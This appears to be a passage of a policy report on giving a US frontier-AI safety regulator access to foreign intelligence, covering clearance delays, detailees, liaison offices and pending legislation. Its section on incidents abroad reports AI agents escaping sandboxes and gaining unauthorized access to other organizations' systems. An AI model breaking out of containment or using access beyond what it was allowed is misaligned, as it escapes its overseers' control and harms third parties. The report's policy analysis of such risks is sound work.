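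Classified intelligence would help the regulator set priorities. If a foreign intelligence service was recruiting data center technicians, the regulator would want staff vetted first. If the service was tampering with imported power equipment, hardware inspections would be more urgent. Foreign computing power is also somewhat relevant, because a thief needs chips to run a stolen model. A state with 100,000 spare H100-equivalents could run one on a scale that a criminal gang could not.

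The regulator could often use this kind of intelligence without revealing it. For example, it can justify a rule requiring hardware inspections by citing the publicly known threat, even if a particular secret operation prompted the rule. CSET similarly notes that intelligence agencies may be unable to show companies a report that would expose a source, but can still teach them the practices that protect the agencies' own facilities.

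### Responding to an incident abroad

H.R. 9925 would require American developers to report their own critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. Rep. Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would allow seven days, and would then give the Commerce Department 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*.

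A laboratory in Shanghai is unlikely to file such a report, and its government may prefer to say nothing. In 1986, monitors at a Swedish power plant detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident. An AI model that escapes a laboratory's control emits no radiation for other countries to detect, so intelligence may be the only early warning.

Such accidents have already happened in the United States. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later warned that its own models had also broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to other organizations (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). If a Chinese agent escaped by a method that would also work on American systems, a regulator would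 need intelligence to learn of the escape, and could then warn developers within hours.

The regulator could also order developers to look for the same weakness. H.R. 9925 lets the Under Secretary demand an extra assessment of the largest developers at any time to monitor significant changes in risk. The bill does not require the Under Secretary to publish the reason, so this is one of its few powers that an official could comfortably use on the basis of secret evidence. Even a vague account of how the agent escaped would give engineers somewhere to start.

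Governments could reduce a regulator's reliance on spying by cooperating on AI incidents. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, recommends that the United States work with other countries, including adversaries, on best practices for responding to AI incidents in real time. If that led governments to warn one another, a regulator would need secret reports mainly to check whether the warnings were complete.

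### Advising on a pause or an international agreement

Along with its limits on capability growth, the SAFE AI draft would let CAISI require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read these provisions as a power to ban fully automated AI research. An official who used that power to slow American developers would face questions about China. If the United States had a nine-month lead and paused for six months while China kept going, the lead would shrink to three months. But an estimate with an 18-month range, as in the invented case, could put the lead anywhere from zero to 18 months. The decision whether to pause depends heavily on intelligence that is probably too imprecise to settle it.

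An agreement with a rival would raise the separate problem of detecting violations. If two governments agreed to limit training runs to 10^26 operations, a state that had hidden 15,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the limit in 193 days by running them at 40 percent utilization. The United States would want to be confident of finding a cluster of that size within about six months. It would rely on its intelligence agencies to find one outside any sites open to inspectors.

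The President and the State Department would negotiate any agreement to limit AI training and judge compliance with it, and the regulator would only advise them. The regulator could say whether 10^26 operations was a sensible limit without seeing any intelligence, but it would need intelligence to judge whether a suspected violation was dangerous, because that depends on what the other side was training.

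### The argument for access

The argument for giving a safety regulator foreign intelligence has four premises:

1. Some of its decisions depend on facts about foreign compute, accidents or spies.
2. Public sources do not reveal those facts in time.
3. The intelligence is precise enough to change the decision.
4. The regulator's own staff would make better use of it than another agency could on their behalf.

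All four premises can plausibly hold for an accident abroad. The third is in doubt for a decision to pause, and the first mostly fails for decisions about thresholds. For approvals, whether the first premise holds depends partly on Congress, which could tell the regulator to weigh foreign competition or to ignore it. A general right to foreign intelligence is therefore harder to defend than access for particular tasks.

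The fourth premise is the least obvious, because the CIA and the NSA already have engineers. IFP offers some evidence for it. Researchers in the AI industry could see almost a year in advance that chips for inference (running a trained model) would also be crucial for developing frontier models. Export controls still did not reflect this when IFP wrote. IFP wanted a technical team to warn officials about such developments, ideally at the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), partly because NIST had higher pay scales and more flexible hiring rules. The team would study unreleased American models alongside foreign chips and models, and few intelligence analysts are likely to know both equally well.

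Each advocate of closer ties wants something narrower than the full argument would support. CSET wants the government to share threat intelligence with companies and to keep using classified data in tests for chemical and biological risks. Egan and colleagues want the government to have more "situational awareness", but their main recommendations for achieving it concern CAISI's role, its budget, and information from American developers. IFP's team would mostly supply analysis to national security officials, though it would need access to some of their information.

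### Objections and replies

Many supporters of regulation make their case without mentioning rivals' progress. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories cited that summer's incidents, whistleblowers' accounts and companies' failure to be fully open about losing control of unreleased models. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous whether China is two years or two weeks behind. On this view, intelligence on foreign clusters is a distraction and could become an excuse for approving a dangerous model.

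CSET's point about competition partly answers the objection, since delaying a model achieves less if an equivalent one is about to appear elsewhere. But any developer can say this about its competitors, and a regulator that always accepted the argument would never delay anything. A better answer is that companies will make claims about China in their applications whether or not the regulator has any intelligence. With access to the evidence, the regulator's staff could find out when a claim is exaggerated.

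In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. Photographs from U-2 spy planes gave President Dwight Eisenhower reason to doubt it, but he could not publish them without exposing the flights. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much more of the country, a secret intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at just 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. Officials with access to the intelligence eventually learned that the warnings were wrong, but for years the public had no way to check them.

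Louise Marie Hurel worries about what closeness to the security agencies does to a safety body. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, she applies the idea of securitization to frontier AI. In security studies, securitization means recasting an issue as an existential threat so urgent that it justifies exceptional measures and fewer people making the decisions. Hurel sees signs of this in the UK's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute, and in CAISI's new focus on national security. She also cites the Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026, that Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not easily comply otherwise.

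Hurel writes about who may use advanced models, and accepts that frontier AI deserves some attention from security agencies. She objects to decisions that a few people make on terms nobody else can see, including the classified threshold in a June 2026 executive order. But the worry also applies to a regulator that reads intelligence. Officials who get a weekly briefing on Chinese clusters may start to see each delay at home as a gain for China, even if their statute never mentions the country.

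The arguments for closer ties give this fear some support. IFP recommends NIST partly because industry trusts it, but proposes giving the NIST team "a clear national security mission". Arnold has written extensively about the harms of government secrecy, yet he wants to treat the riskiest models as state secrets, and one of his main reasons is the danger that China will build advanced general AI first. Someone who is first worried about the theft of model weights can quite quickly come to believe that their country must win an AI race.

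One reply is that the regulator would face security politics even without access to intelligence, since it would share a department with BIS, and CAISI already tests Chinese models. A stronger reply is that the regulator could limit what the intelligence affects. Some forensic laboratories have examiners record what they see in a crime-scene sample before they learn anything about the suspect, so that knowing about the suspect does not bias how they read the sample. A regulator could likewise have its engineers finish and sign their assessment of a model's hazard before anyone adds information about rivals. If the engineers found the model dangerous and the Secretary approved it anyway because of China, their finding would at least be on record.

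Secret claims about rivals are also hard to contest. In the invented case, an official who favored release could tell the President that the foreign run might have reached 7.8 × 10^26 operations, and an official who favored delay could say it might have fallen short of 10^26. Both would be quoting the same report accurately, but the developer, the press and most of Congress could not tell that either had picked one end of a range. CSET, which favors sharing intelligence, warns that excessive government secrecy could lead to mistrust and misunderstanding between countries.

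Outsiders may not know whom to challenge. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), senators asked the administration which agencies and officials evaluate the risks of AI models and decide on their release, and what roles the Commerce Department, CAISI and the NSA play. If senators have to ask this, a company or a member of the public has little chance of disputing the evidence behind a decision.

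Supporters of access reply that without it, the regulator would have to accept summaries from agencies that have their own interests. The Defense Department, for example, may want to use the model that the regulator is considering delaying. This is a good argument from the regulator's point of view, but access would not help the developer or the public, who would have one more agency acting on evidence they cannot see. Access would let the regulator question the assumptions behind an estimate. A summary might give only the central figure, 3.1 × 10^26 operations. An engineer with the full report could see that most of the uncertainty came from the chip count and ask the analysts whether anyone had a purchase record.

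## Cleared staff and detailees

An engineer at the regulator needs access to the classified report on a foreign cluster before asking whether anyone has a purchase record for the cluster. The regulator could have its own employees cleared or borrow intelligence officers who already have clearances. Its own engineers would know the American model under review but could wait most of a year for access. Borrowed officers could often start reading within days, but another agency would control their careers and much of what they see.

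### Clearance times

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) reported in November 2025 that a Secret clearance takes several months on average, and that a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. *Security Clearance Process*, a page on the U.S. Intelligence Community's recruitment site, gives an average of 9 to 12 months for the agencies' own hires and warns that an existing clearance may not shorten the process.

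Official average vetting times have fallen since then. Vetting for the high-risk tier, which includes Top Secret clearances, took an average of 148 days in early 2026, down from 220 in the summer of 2025, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The tier that includes Secret clearances took 85 days. The council, a group of senior officials that oversees federal vetting, has set targets of 75 days for the high-risk tier and 40 for the tier that includes Secret.

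These averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases, a practice the council is now ending. For defense contractors, the trade site ClearanceJobs reports newer figures that count every case: 243 days for Top Secret and 197 for Secret. Of the 243 days, the background investigation took 97. Adjudication, in which officials weigh the results and decide, took 126.

Automation may eventually change this. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts most federal background investigations, says AI is cutting the checks from months to hours (DiMolfetta 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). But DCSA's investigations for high-risk posts still averaged 82 days in the spring of 2026. Even if investigations became instant, the average contractor would still wait 146 days for a Top Secret clearance.

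Hiring adds to the delay, since even the faster federal routes routinely take three to six months, according to LawAI. If vetting began only after that and took 148 to 243 days, an engineer would first read a Top Secret report about 8 to 14 months after the regulator started recruiting. The bill would give the regulator 180 days for each of its first three sets of rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Many of the engineers working on those rules would therefore not have access in time.

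### How reliable the figures are

Even the official averages may be unreliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, checked 305 clearance statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) finds that 63 percent were inaccurate or incomplete. Of the 42 statistics on timeliness, 36 were wrong and a third were off by at least 20 percent. The seven agencies are not a representative sample, but together they report on more than 90 percent of all people with clearances.

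Most of the timing errors came from one mistake at DCSA. The DNI's rules drop the slowest cases overall, but DCSA dropped the slowest cases in each phase separately. In a made-up example with ten applicants, nine spend 20 days on the opening paperwork. The tenth spends 110 days on it but has such a quick investigation that someone else is slowest overall. The DNI's rules drop that other person, so paperwork averages (8 × 20 + 110) ÷ 9 = 30 days. DCSA's method drops the 110-day case from the paperwork phase, so the average is 20 days.

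In the real data, this error lowered the average for the opening phase at the General Services Administration from 36 days to 28. The DNI's measure also made the process look faster by leaving out the time applicants spend completing and correcting their forms, which can add up to 15 days.

DCSA corrected its method from the start of fiscal year 2025, so newer figures should be more accurate. But GAO also found that the DNI's office had no adequate process for checking the data that agencies send. Because the errors made waits look shorter than they were, a new agency has good reason to plan for longer waits than the published averages suggest.

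### People and rooms

Noncitizens are not eligible for a clearance, which would rule out some of the best candidates. LawAI notes that immigrants make up a large share of the top AI talent in the United States. The government can give a noncitizen a "limited access authorization", but this does not cover Top Secret or compartmented material. Most civil-service jobs are closed to noncitizens anyway, so the rule would mainly affect contractors, academic advisers and employees of the private auditors.

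Citizens can also be denied a clearance, or decide not to apply for one. Experts told LawAI that some agencies tolerate almost no past drug use, while others overlook use from several years ago. Many AI engineers also own stock in the companies that the regulator would oversee. Owning stock doesn't prevent a clearance, but federal criminal law bars officials from working on matters that directly affect their own finances. An engineer who has the right clearance and knows the model might therefore have to stay off the case.

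The regulator would also need a secure room. An accrediting official must approve the facility's security plan before construction begins and inspect the result before anyone brings in compartmented material. At an assumed $1,000 per square foot, a 2,000-square-foot suite would cost $2 million, which a federal regulator could probably afford. The delay would be harder to reduce with money, and Chung describes BIS waiting years for new facilities. The regulator could share another agency's room in the meantime, though BIS, its likely neighbor, already has too few secure rooms.

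### Interim clearances and one-time access

An interim clearance lets someone start classified work after a first review of their paperwork, while the full investigation continues. LawAI's experts say this can save several months, but some agencies restrict interim clearance holders so heavily that the clearance is of little use. An agency that owns a sensitive compartment may refuse to admit interim holders.

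Unlike an interim clearance, a "preliminary determination" only allows a new employee to begin work. About 80 percent of people in vetting start this way, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). An engineer with only a preliminary determination could test American models in the regulator's laboratory within weeks but could not read a classified report on Chinese models.

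Officials can also give someone short-term access to a particular secret. In a "read-in", a security officer explains what a compartment protects, and the person signs an agreement not to disclose it. Separately, Executive Order 12968 (1995) lets an agency give a person who already has a clearance temporary access to a higher level. This access can last up to 180 days and covers only specific information that the agency lists in writing. If the information belongs to another agency, that agency must agree.

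The order does not help engineers who have no clearance, so the regulator should get Secret clearances for many engineers early. These are quicker to obtain than higher clearances, and their holders could then be given higher-level access for a single case. LawAI suggests a similar approach for outside specialists, in which the government would hire and clear them in advance, then leave them in their ordinary jobs until a crisis.

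In an emergency, Executive Order 13526 also lets an agency head disclose classified information to someone without a clearance when this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. This exception would probably cover an attack on hospitals by an AI agent that had escaped from a foreign laboratory, but it would not cover a dispute over whether to delay a product by 90 days.

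### Agency heads and commissioners

The President and Vice President need no clearance, because their access comes with their office. Appointees below them normally go through a background investigation, but the President can speed up their access. On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered immediate interim Top Secret clearances, with access to compartmented intelligence, for people on a list from the White House Counsel. These clearances were valid for up to six months.

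A Secretary of Commerce would normally have access to classified intelligence soon after taking office. The Under Secretary for AI Security might have to wait longer, because the Secretary would choose this official under H.R. 9925 and vetting might not begin until then. The Secretary could avoid a gap by picking someone who already had a clearance, but that would favor candidates from the security agencies.

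None of the leading bills would create a commission. If Congress created one, every member would need access to the same compartments so that they all voted on the same evidence.

### How a detail works

Most of the terms of a detail are quite mundane. The Department of Commerce's *Memorandum of Agreement Establishing a Reimbursable Detail* is a template that the regulator could adapt. The process would run roughly as follows:

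1. The two agencies sign an agreement that names the officer, the work and the legal authority. The usual authority is the Economy Act, which lets one agency buy services from another. An official of the borrowing agency must find that the money is available, that the loan is in the government's interest, and that no company could do the work as cheaply or conveniently. The last finding should be easy when the work is reading secret reports.
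2. The borrower normally pays the officer's actual salary and benefits. A free loan needs closer legal review, as GSA's *External details* guidance for the General Services Administration's own staff makes clear. In general, the work must also serve a purpose for which the lender has its own funds.
3. The borrower directs the daily work and provides an office. It reports the officer's hours to the lender every two weeks. If the lender asks, the borrower also writes an evaluation based on the performance plan already issued to the officer.
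4. The agencies settle what the officer may read and whom the officer may brief. The template has no clause on clearances or classified information, so they would have to add one. Without it, the lender could close the officer's accounts or withdraw access to a compartment while the loan continued on paper.
5. The loan ends on an agreed date, or earlier if either agency gives written notice. The template leaves the notice period blank.

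The main advantage of a detailed officer is an existing clearance, but the borrowing agency still has to accept it. LawAI finds that this can take weeks or months when employees move between agencies, even if the clearance is at a higher level than the new job requires. Within the Defense Department, it takes about two days. GAO has urged the DNI to address the concerns that make some agencies mistrust others' clearance processes.

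Commerce could also lend the regulator a cleared officer from BIS. The officer would already know about chip exports, but the loan would leave BIS with fewer people. Loans within the department must be renewed in writing every 120 days.

### Chung's proposal for BIS

The most developed proposal for borrowing officers concerns export controls. Chung proposes placing about ten officers from the CIA, the NSA, the NGA and Treasury's financial intelligence office with BIS's enforcement staff. They would come from teams that already work on compute and smuggling, and would include analysts, technical specialists and targeting officers, who identify the people and companies an agency should collect intelligence on.

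The agencies would set this up through memoranda of understanding, which Chung says would require no new legislation, legal authority or budget. The DNI's office could supply temporary secure space and computer networks. The officers would bring intelligence into daily licensing and monitoring, not only into particular cases. They might trace the hidden owners of foreign buyers or, before BIS issued a new rule, work out how a Chinese company would try to get around it.

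Chung presents the ten officers as a pilot program. He expects them to show that daily cooperation is worthwhile, after which Congress would pay for permanent rooms and classified systems. Eventually, he would like a revived Export Enforcement Coordination Center to house a joint unit, which would also work with CAISI.

The proposal is modest and could start quickly, but the claim about the budget needs qualification. Ten officers, at an assumed $250,000 each, would cost $2.5 million a year, which BIS would have to find under the Economy Act. If the lending agencies paid instead, they would have to show that the work served their own missions. They probably could for export enforcement, since the DNI already has orders to prioritize intelligence on foreign AI.

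It is also hard to say how much difference ten officers would make. Public audits of lent staff mostly concern bookkeeping. GAO's *Personnel Practices* (1999), for instance, finds that several agencies were supposed to be paid for employees they lent to the Small Business Administration but never billed it. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* report covers exchanges with non-federal organizations, which the agencies it examined seldom used. There appears to be no public evaluation of whether intelligence officers on loan improved a civilian agency's decisions. Chung, a former officer, expects that they would, and that judgment is worth something, but it hasn't been tested.

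### A safety regulator as the host

If the officers went to the AI regulator instead of BIS, they would need a different mix of skills. People who track smugglers can help estimate the size of a cluster, but the regulator would often care more about a laboratory's release plans, an accident, or an attempt to steal weights. A few officers might be enough, perhaps one who follows Chinese laboratories, one from counterintelligence, and an engineer from an Energy Department laboratory. Some could work part-time, which the Commerce template allows.

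The companies' fears would also be harder to calm. Chung accepts that exporters may worry about spy agencies seeing the commercial information they give BIS. He proposes to separate companies' compliance reports from intelligence work, to let inspectors general or outside reviewers check the separation, and to stress that the officers look at foreign evasion and not at American companies' operations. The first two safeguards would also work well at a safety regulator, but the third would not, because such a regulator exists to look inside American companies. A detailee there could easily end up in a meeting about an unreleased American model.

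The law may restrict what such an officer does. By statute, the CIA has no police, subpoena or law-enforcement powers and no internal security functions. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill that would place the same limits on the DNI. A CIA officer could probably explain a foreign training run to the regulator without breaking the law, but might break it by helping to draft an order against an American company.

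A partial precedent from the 1980s suggests that an agency's legal limits can still apply to employees it lends to another agency. The United States Information Agency (USIA) lent employees free of charge to a State Department office that promoted the government's Latin America policy. The law barred USIA from spending its funds to influence public opinion in the United States. GAO concluded that the loans may have broken this law if the employees' work was aimed at the American public. The decision concerned the use of USIA's funds, so reimbursing the lending agency would remove that particular problem.

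### The cluster case

In the hypothetical case of the 100,000-chip cluster, the regulator must decide whether to hold back an American model for 90 days. The table shows who could read the report in time, assuming it is Top Secret and a secure room is available.

| Reader | Likely wait for access | What the reader knows best |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer with no clearance | About 148 days, at the average for early 2026 | The American model |
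| Engineer with a Secret clearance | Days or weeks, if the originating agency agrees and the report is not compartmented | The American model |
| Engineer with a Top Secret clearance and any compartments needed | None | The American model |
| Detailee from an intelligence agency | None, if the lender has kept the officer's access open | How analysts reached the estimate |

If the regulator waits until an intelligence report on a foreign laboratory arrives to request an engineer's clearance, the clearance will come too late. A detailee from an intelligence agency could question the analysts the same day but may not be able to tell whether the laboratory could match an American model. That depends on algorithms and test results that the regulator's engineers know better. The detailee and a cleared engineer would be most useful reading the report together.

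If the regulator's director has no clearance yet, the detailee may not share the estimate, even in paraphrase, and might be able to say only "I would delay the model". A director who follows this advice has in effect let another agency's employee make the decision, while one who ignores it gets no benefit from the detailee's access. Even a bare recommendation may reveal something about the intelligence, since everyone in the office knows which reports the detailee reads.

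The director could keep control of the judgment about what matters by choosing the figures for harm and cost in advance, publishing or recording them, and working out the cutoff, which was 60 percent in the earlier example. The detailee would then only have to say whether, according to the intelligence, the share of harm that would happen anyway is above or below that cutoff. But the answer would still come from classified material, so the originating agency would have to agree to let the detailee give it. The director would also have no way to notice if the detailee had misread the report.

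It would be simpler to give the director access before the regulator clears anyone else or borrows any officers. The alternative is to send the decision to the Secretary, who would have access. The Secretary decides on emergency orders under H.R. 9925 anyway, but sending routine decisions there too would defeat the purpose of a specialized regulator, and the Secretary would still need engineers who could read the report.

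### Objections to detailees

A detailee's next promotion usually depends on the lending agency. If the Defense Department wants to use the model under review, an officer from one of its agencies may be slow to present intelligence that favors a delay. The officer may do this in good faith, because people tend to trust the assessments of colleagues they have worked with for years. The regulator could borrow officers from agencies with different interests and insist on a written evaluation that counts toward promotion. It would also help if the regulator had at least one engineer of its own who could read the same reports and disagree with the detailees.

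A detailee who learns about weaknesses in an unreleased American model might also feel bound by loyalty to tell the NSA, which could use them. The regulator could require detailees to sign an agreement covering companies' secrets, and keep them away from company files unless a case required it, but they would still remember what they had learned after returning to their agency.

Frequent rotation also has drawbacks. If a detail lasts two years and the officer needs six months to understand how AI developers test their models, the regulator loses a quarter of the officer's time to learning. Longer details would reduce that share, but an officer who spends five years away from their home agency no longer knows the current sources or the analysts behind the reports, so some turnover is useful. Staggered terms would at least keep the officers from all leaving at once.

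Recall is a more serious weakness, because the lending agency will most want its people back in a crisis, when the regulator also needs them. The Department of Commerce's *Reimbursable Detail Agreement Checklist* includes a check that either side can cancel the agreement on written notice. A 90-day notice period would protect the regulator through most single decisions, but it would be a weak guarantee. Under the template, disputes the agencies cannot settle within 30 days go to more senior officials, and the head of an intelligence agency may well outrank an Under Secretary of Commerce.

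The lending agency also chooses which reports the officer sees. S. 4615 would clarify that the DNI can share intelligence with other federal agencies, but that permission would not oblige the DNI to share it. An agency could send a capable officer and still quietly withhold its reports on one Chinese laboratory. The regulator's own cleared engineers would have the same problem, since they would depend on the same agencies for reports and might not know what to request. A detailee is more likely to notice a gap because they have seen what the agency normally produces on a subject. The regulator could keep a log of the reports that its detailees request but do not receive. If the Under Secretary later had to decide on the 90-day delay without knowing the laboratory's release plans, the log would show whether anyone had asked for them.

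## Intelligence offices, liaison offices and requests for assessments

A regulator that relies on detailees can read intelligence only while the agencies that lend them allow it. A permanent arrangement would be harder to withdraw in a crisis. There are four main kinds, and people often confuse them because each puts a civilian agency in touch with people who hold clearances:

- An intelligence office belongs to the intelligence community. It produces intelligence for its department as well as receiving it.
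- A liaison office asks for intelligence and passes it on. It collects none and stays outside the intelligence community.
- A counterintelligence office protects a department from foreign spies. It may know nothing about Chinese training runs.
- A request for an assessment needs no intelligence staff at the regulator. The regulator sends a question to agencies that have the intelligence, and they send back an answer.

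### Intelligence offices at Treasury and Energy

A 2003 statute created Treasury's Office of Intelligence and Analysis to receive, analyze and distribute foreign intelligence related to the department's work. An assistant secretary runs it and answers to the same under secretary who oversees economic sanctions. Treasury is a useful precedent for an AI regulator because it uses intelligence to impose binding restrictions on private companies. Its officials can read classified reports on who really owns a firm that supplies smuggled chips, then blacklist the firm and publish a short unclassified notice.

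The Energy Department's intelligence office dates back to the Second World War, when the United States was spying on Germany's nuclear program and guarding its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy’s Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence (OICI)* (2024). The Atomic Energy Commission, created in 1946, had an office that dealt with the CIA and the FBI. In 1974 Congress broke up the commission, moving the regulation of nuclear power to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the intelligence work to a separate research and development agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

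Congress could easily divide responsibility for AI in the same way. The Defense and Energy Departments, which build or buy powerful models, already have intelligence offices, but the leading bills would not give the regulator one.

Energy's office reports directly to the Secretary, under the U.S. Code's *Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence* provision. Its money comes from the National Intelligence Program, the budget the DNI oversees, and the amount is classified. The Secretary needs the DNI's agreement to appoint the director and must consult the DNI before removing one. In return, the department gets analysts who specialize in its own subjects and an operations center that can exchange the most classified messages with the White House at any hour.

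The department's intelligence offices also multiplied for a time. In 1998, amid fears that China had penetrated the weapons laboratories, President Clinton split the department's intelligence and counterintelligence work into two offices. Congress soon added another counterintelligence office for the nuclear weapons agency inside the department. By 2002, the Senate Intelligence Committee was complaining that the two counterintelligence offices shared headquarters staff and left responsibility unclear. Congress abolished the newer one a few years later. Commerce could have the same problem if BIS, the AI regulator and the Secretary each had a separate channel to the intelligence agencies.

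Commerce could get an intelligence office without a new statute, because existing law lets the President, or the DNI and a department head together, designate new members of the intelligence community. One office could serve both BIS and the regulator. Membership would give the department a much stronger claim to reports on foreign compute, but the DNI would gain a say over the office's budget and probably over who ran it. If the regulator itself joined, AI developers would hand their secrets directly to a member of the intelligence community.

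### The nuclear regulator's liaison staff

The NRC has a small liaison unit, the Intelligence Liaison and Threat Assessment Branch. Its cleared staff read reports from intelligence and law enforcement agencies, judge whether they matter for reactors or nuclear materials, and ask the agencies to follow up. The staff brief the commission's managers, and the commission can warn plant operators. Their assessments also inform the rule on what kind of attack a plant must be able to resist.

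No statute appears to require the branch by name. The commission runs it under its general powers to protect nuclear facilities and pays for it from its own budget. The branch is part of the office for nuclear security and incident response, which reports to the commission's top staff official.

An AI regulator could copy this model fairly cheaply. Five people at an assumed $250,000 each would cost $1.25 million a year, plus the cost of the secure room. Unlike detailees, they would be the regulator's own employees, so no other agency could recall them. Over time, they would also learn which agency to ask about a laboratory's release plans and which to ask about a shipment of chips.

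But a liaison office cannot make anyone collect intelligence. If no agency is watching a particular Chinese laboratory, the regulator can only ask the DNI to give it higher priority. The NRC has an easier job, since it needs warnings about threats to a known set of American sites. An AI regulator would need to know what foreign laboratories are about to do, and its questions could change every month.

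### Agriculture's counterintelligence office

In December 2023, Congress told the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) to seek an agreement with the Secretary of Agriculture to set up a counterintelligence office at the department's headquarters. Under the U.S. Code's *Intelligence Community Counterintelligence Office at the Department of Agriculture* section, the DNI appoints the office's director, who must come from the intelligence community and serves for three years. The head of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, part of the DNI's organization, supervises the office's director. The Secretary chooses only the deputy, who must have worked in the department. The DNI pays for the staff, the computers and any renovation.

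Most of the office's duties concern spies, but it must also supply finished intelligence on subjects related to the department's work "as appropriate" and ensure that critical intelligence relevant to the Secretary is requested and distributed in time. An office like this could therefore also serve as a liaison office. That would depend on the director, whose supervisor runs a counterintelligence agency and may have little interest in whether the department's rules are well informed.

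### Team Telecom

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses international telecommunications services, relies on requests for assessments. When a company with significant foreign ownership applies, the FCC generally refers the application to a group known as Team Telecom, made up of the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense Departments. President Trump gave the group formal rules in April 2020 with Executive Order 13913, which made the Attorney General its chair. A review runs roughly as follows:

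1. The group questions the company about its owners, equipment and customers.
2. The DNI writes an assessment of the threat to national security. It is due within 30 days of the chair requesting it or finding the company's answers complete, whichever is earlier.
3. The group has 120 days for its first review and can take 90 more if the case is difficult.
4. It advises the FCC to grant the license, grant it with conditions or refuse it. The FCC usually defers to the group on national security but makes the decision itself.

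The deadlines respond to long delays. China Mobile applied for a license in 2011, but the agencies did not recommend refusing it until July 2018, and the FCC refused it in May 2019. China Telecom later went to court after losing its license.

An AI regulator could use the same method without needing security clearances for many people. In the hypothetical case of the 100,000-chip cluster, it might ask whether the foreign laboratory is likely to publish an equally capable model within 90 days. A full 120-day review would finish too late to inform this decision. But if the DNI alone had to answer within 30 days, the regulator would still have 60 days in which to keep the American model off the market or allow its early release.

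The arrangement works only if the DNI must answer requests for assessments. Executive Order 13913 requires the DNI to write the assessments, but no such order covers AI safety. A President could issue one without Congress, though a successor could revoke it. The new order would also need to set a different chair or membership if the Defense Department wanted to use the model under review.

The regulator would also have to rely on an answer it had no part in preparing. Section 603 of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's pending *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) could make such answers more informative by writing existing analytic standards into law. In assessments that drew on several types of intelligence, analysts would have to explain what caused their uncertainty, separate assumptions from evidence and consider alternatives. However, the bill would not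 require a section explaining these points in reports under 300 words, so the regulator should ask for a report of at least that length.

The table compares the arrangements as they exist now.

| Arrangement | Legal basis | Reporting line | Funding | What reaches the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury's intelligence office | 2003 statute | Under secretary who oversees sanctions | National Intelligence Program | Original analysis and other agencies' reports |
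| Energy's intelligence office | Statute | Secretary | National Intelligence Program, amount classified | Original analysis and other agencies' reports |
| NRC liaison branch | General powers of the commission | Commission's security office | Commission's own budget | Selected reports and staff assessments |
| Agriculture's counterintelligence office | 2023 statute, needs the Secretary's agreement | National Counterintelligence and Security Center | DNI | Warnings about spies, other intelligence "as appropriate" |
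| Team Telecom | Executive order | Attorney General as chair | Member agencies' own budgets | A recommendation and reasons |

### The intelligence bill for fiscal 2027

The same Senate bill, S. 4615, would change what Commerce and other civilian agencies receive. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved it 14–3 on May 20, 2026. The House committee's version, approved in July, would strengthen information sharing across the government on AI threats, safety and security, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026).

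S. 4615 appears to be still pending in early December 2026. Last year's intelligence act became law as part of the annual defense bill, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that negotiators released the agreed defense bill on December 8, 2025, and the President signed it ten days later. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still lobbying on this year's defense bill in October, when it sent the armed services committees its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). If S. 4615 does not pass in some form before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again in the next Congress.

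**Section 606** would create a counterintelligence office at Commerce, with almost the same wording as the Agriculture law. This section is the most likely to help an AI regulator in the department. The DNI could pay to renovate and equip a secure building and connect it to the Secret and Top Secret networks, which Commerce badly needs. The office would also have to give "appropriate personnel" finished intelligence related to the department's work without delay.

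A safety regulator could not count on being among the recipients, because the office would sit within the Office of the Secretary and its director might reasonably decide that export licensing came first. Congress could fix this by naming the regulator as a recipient. The office could also open late, because the DNI would have until January 1, 2028, to seek to establish it.

Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, opposes the office as "a wrongheaded and unnecessary expansion of the Intelligence Community". He also objects that the bill would put the head of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center in charge of the office while ending the Senate's power to confirm that official. Wyden voted against the bill, but his joint explanation with Senator Martin Heinrich concerned classified activities and the committee's refusal to debate them.

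Section 609 would allow, but not require, the DNI to share intelligence with other federal agencies. It would also limit the legal definition of intelligence to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. Senator Tom Cotton, the committee's chairman, and four other Republicans defend this as a response to intelligence offices that moved into purely domestic work under President Biden.

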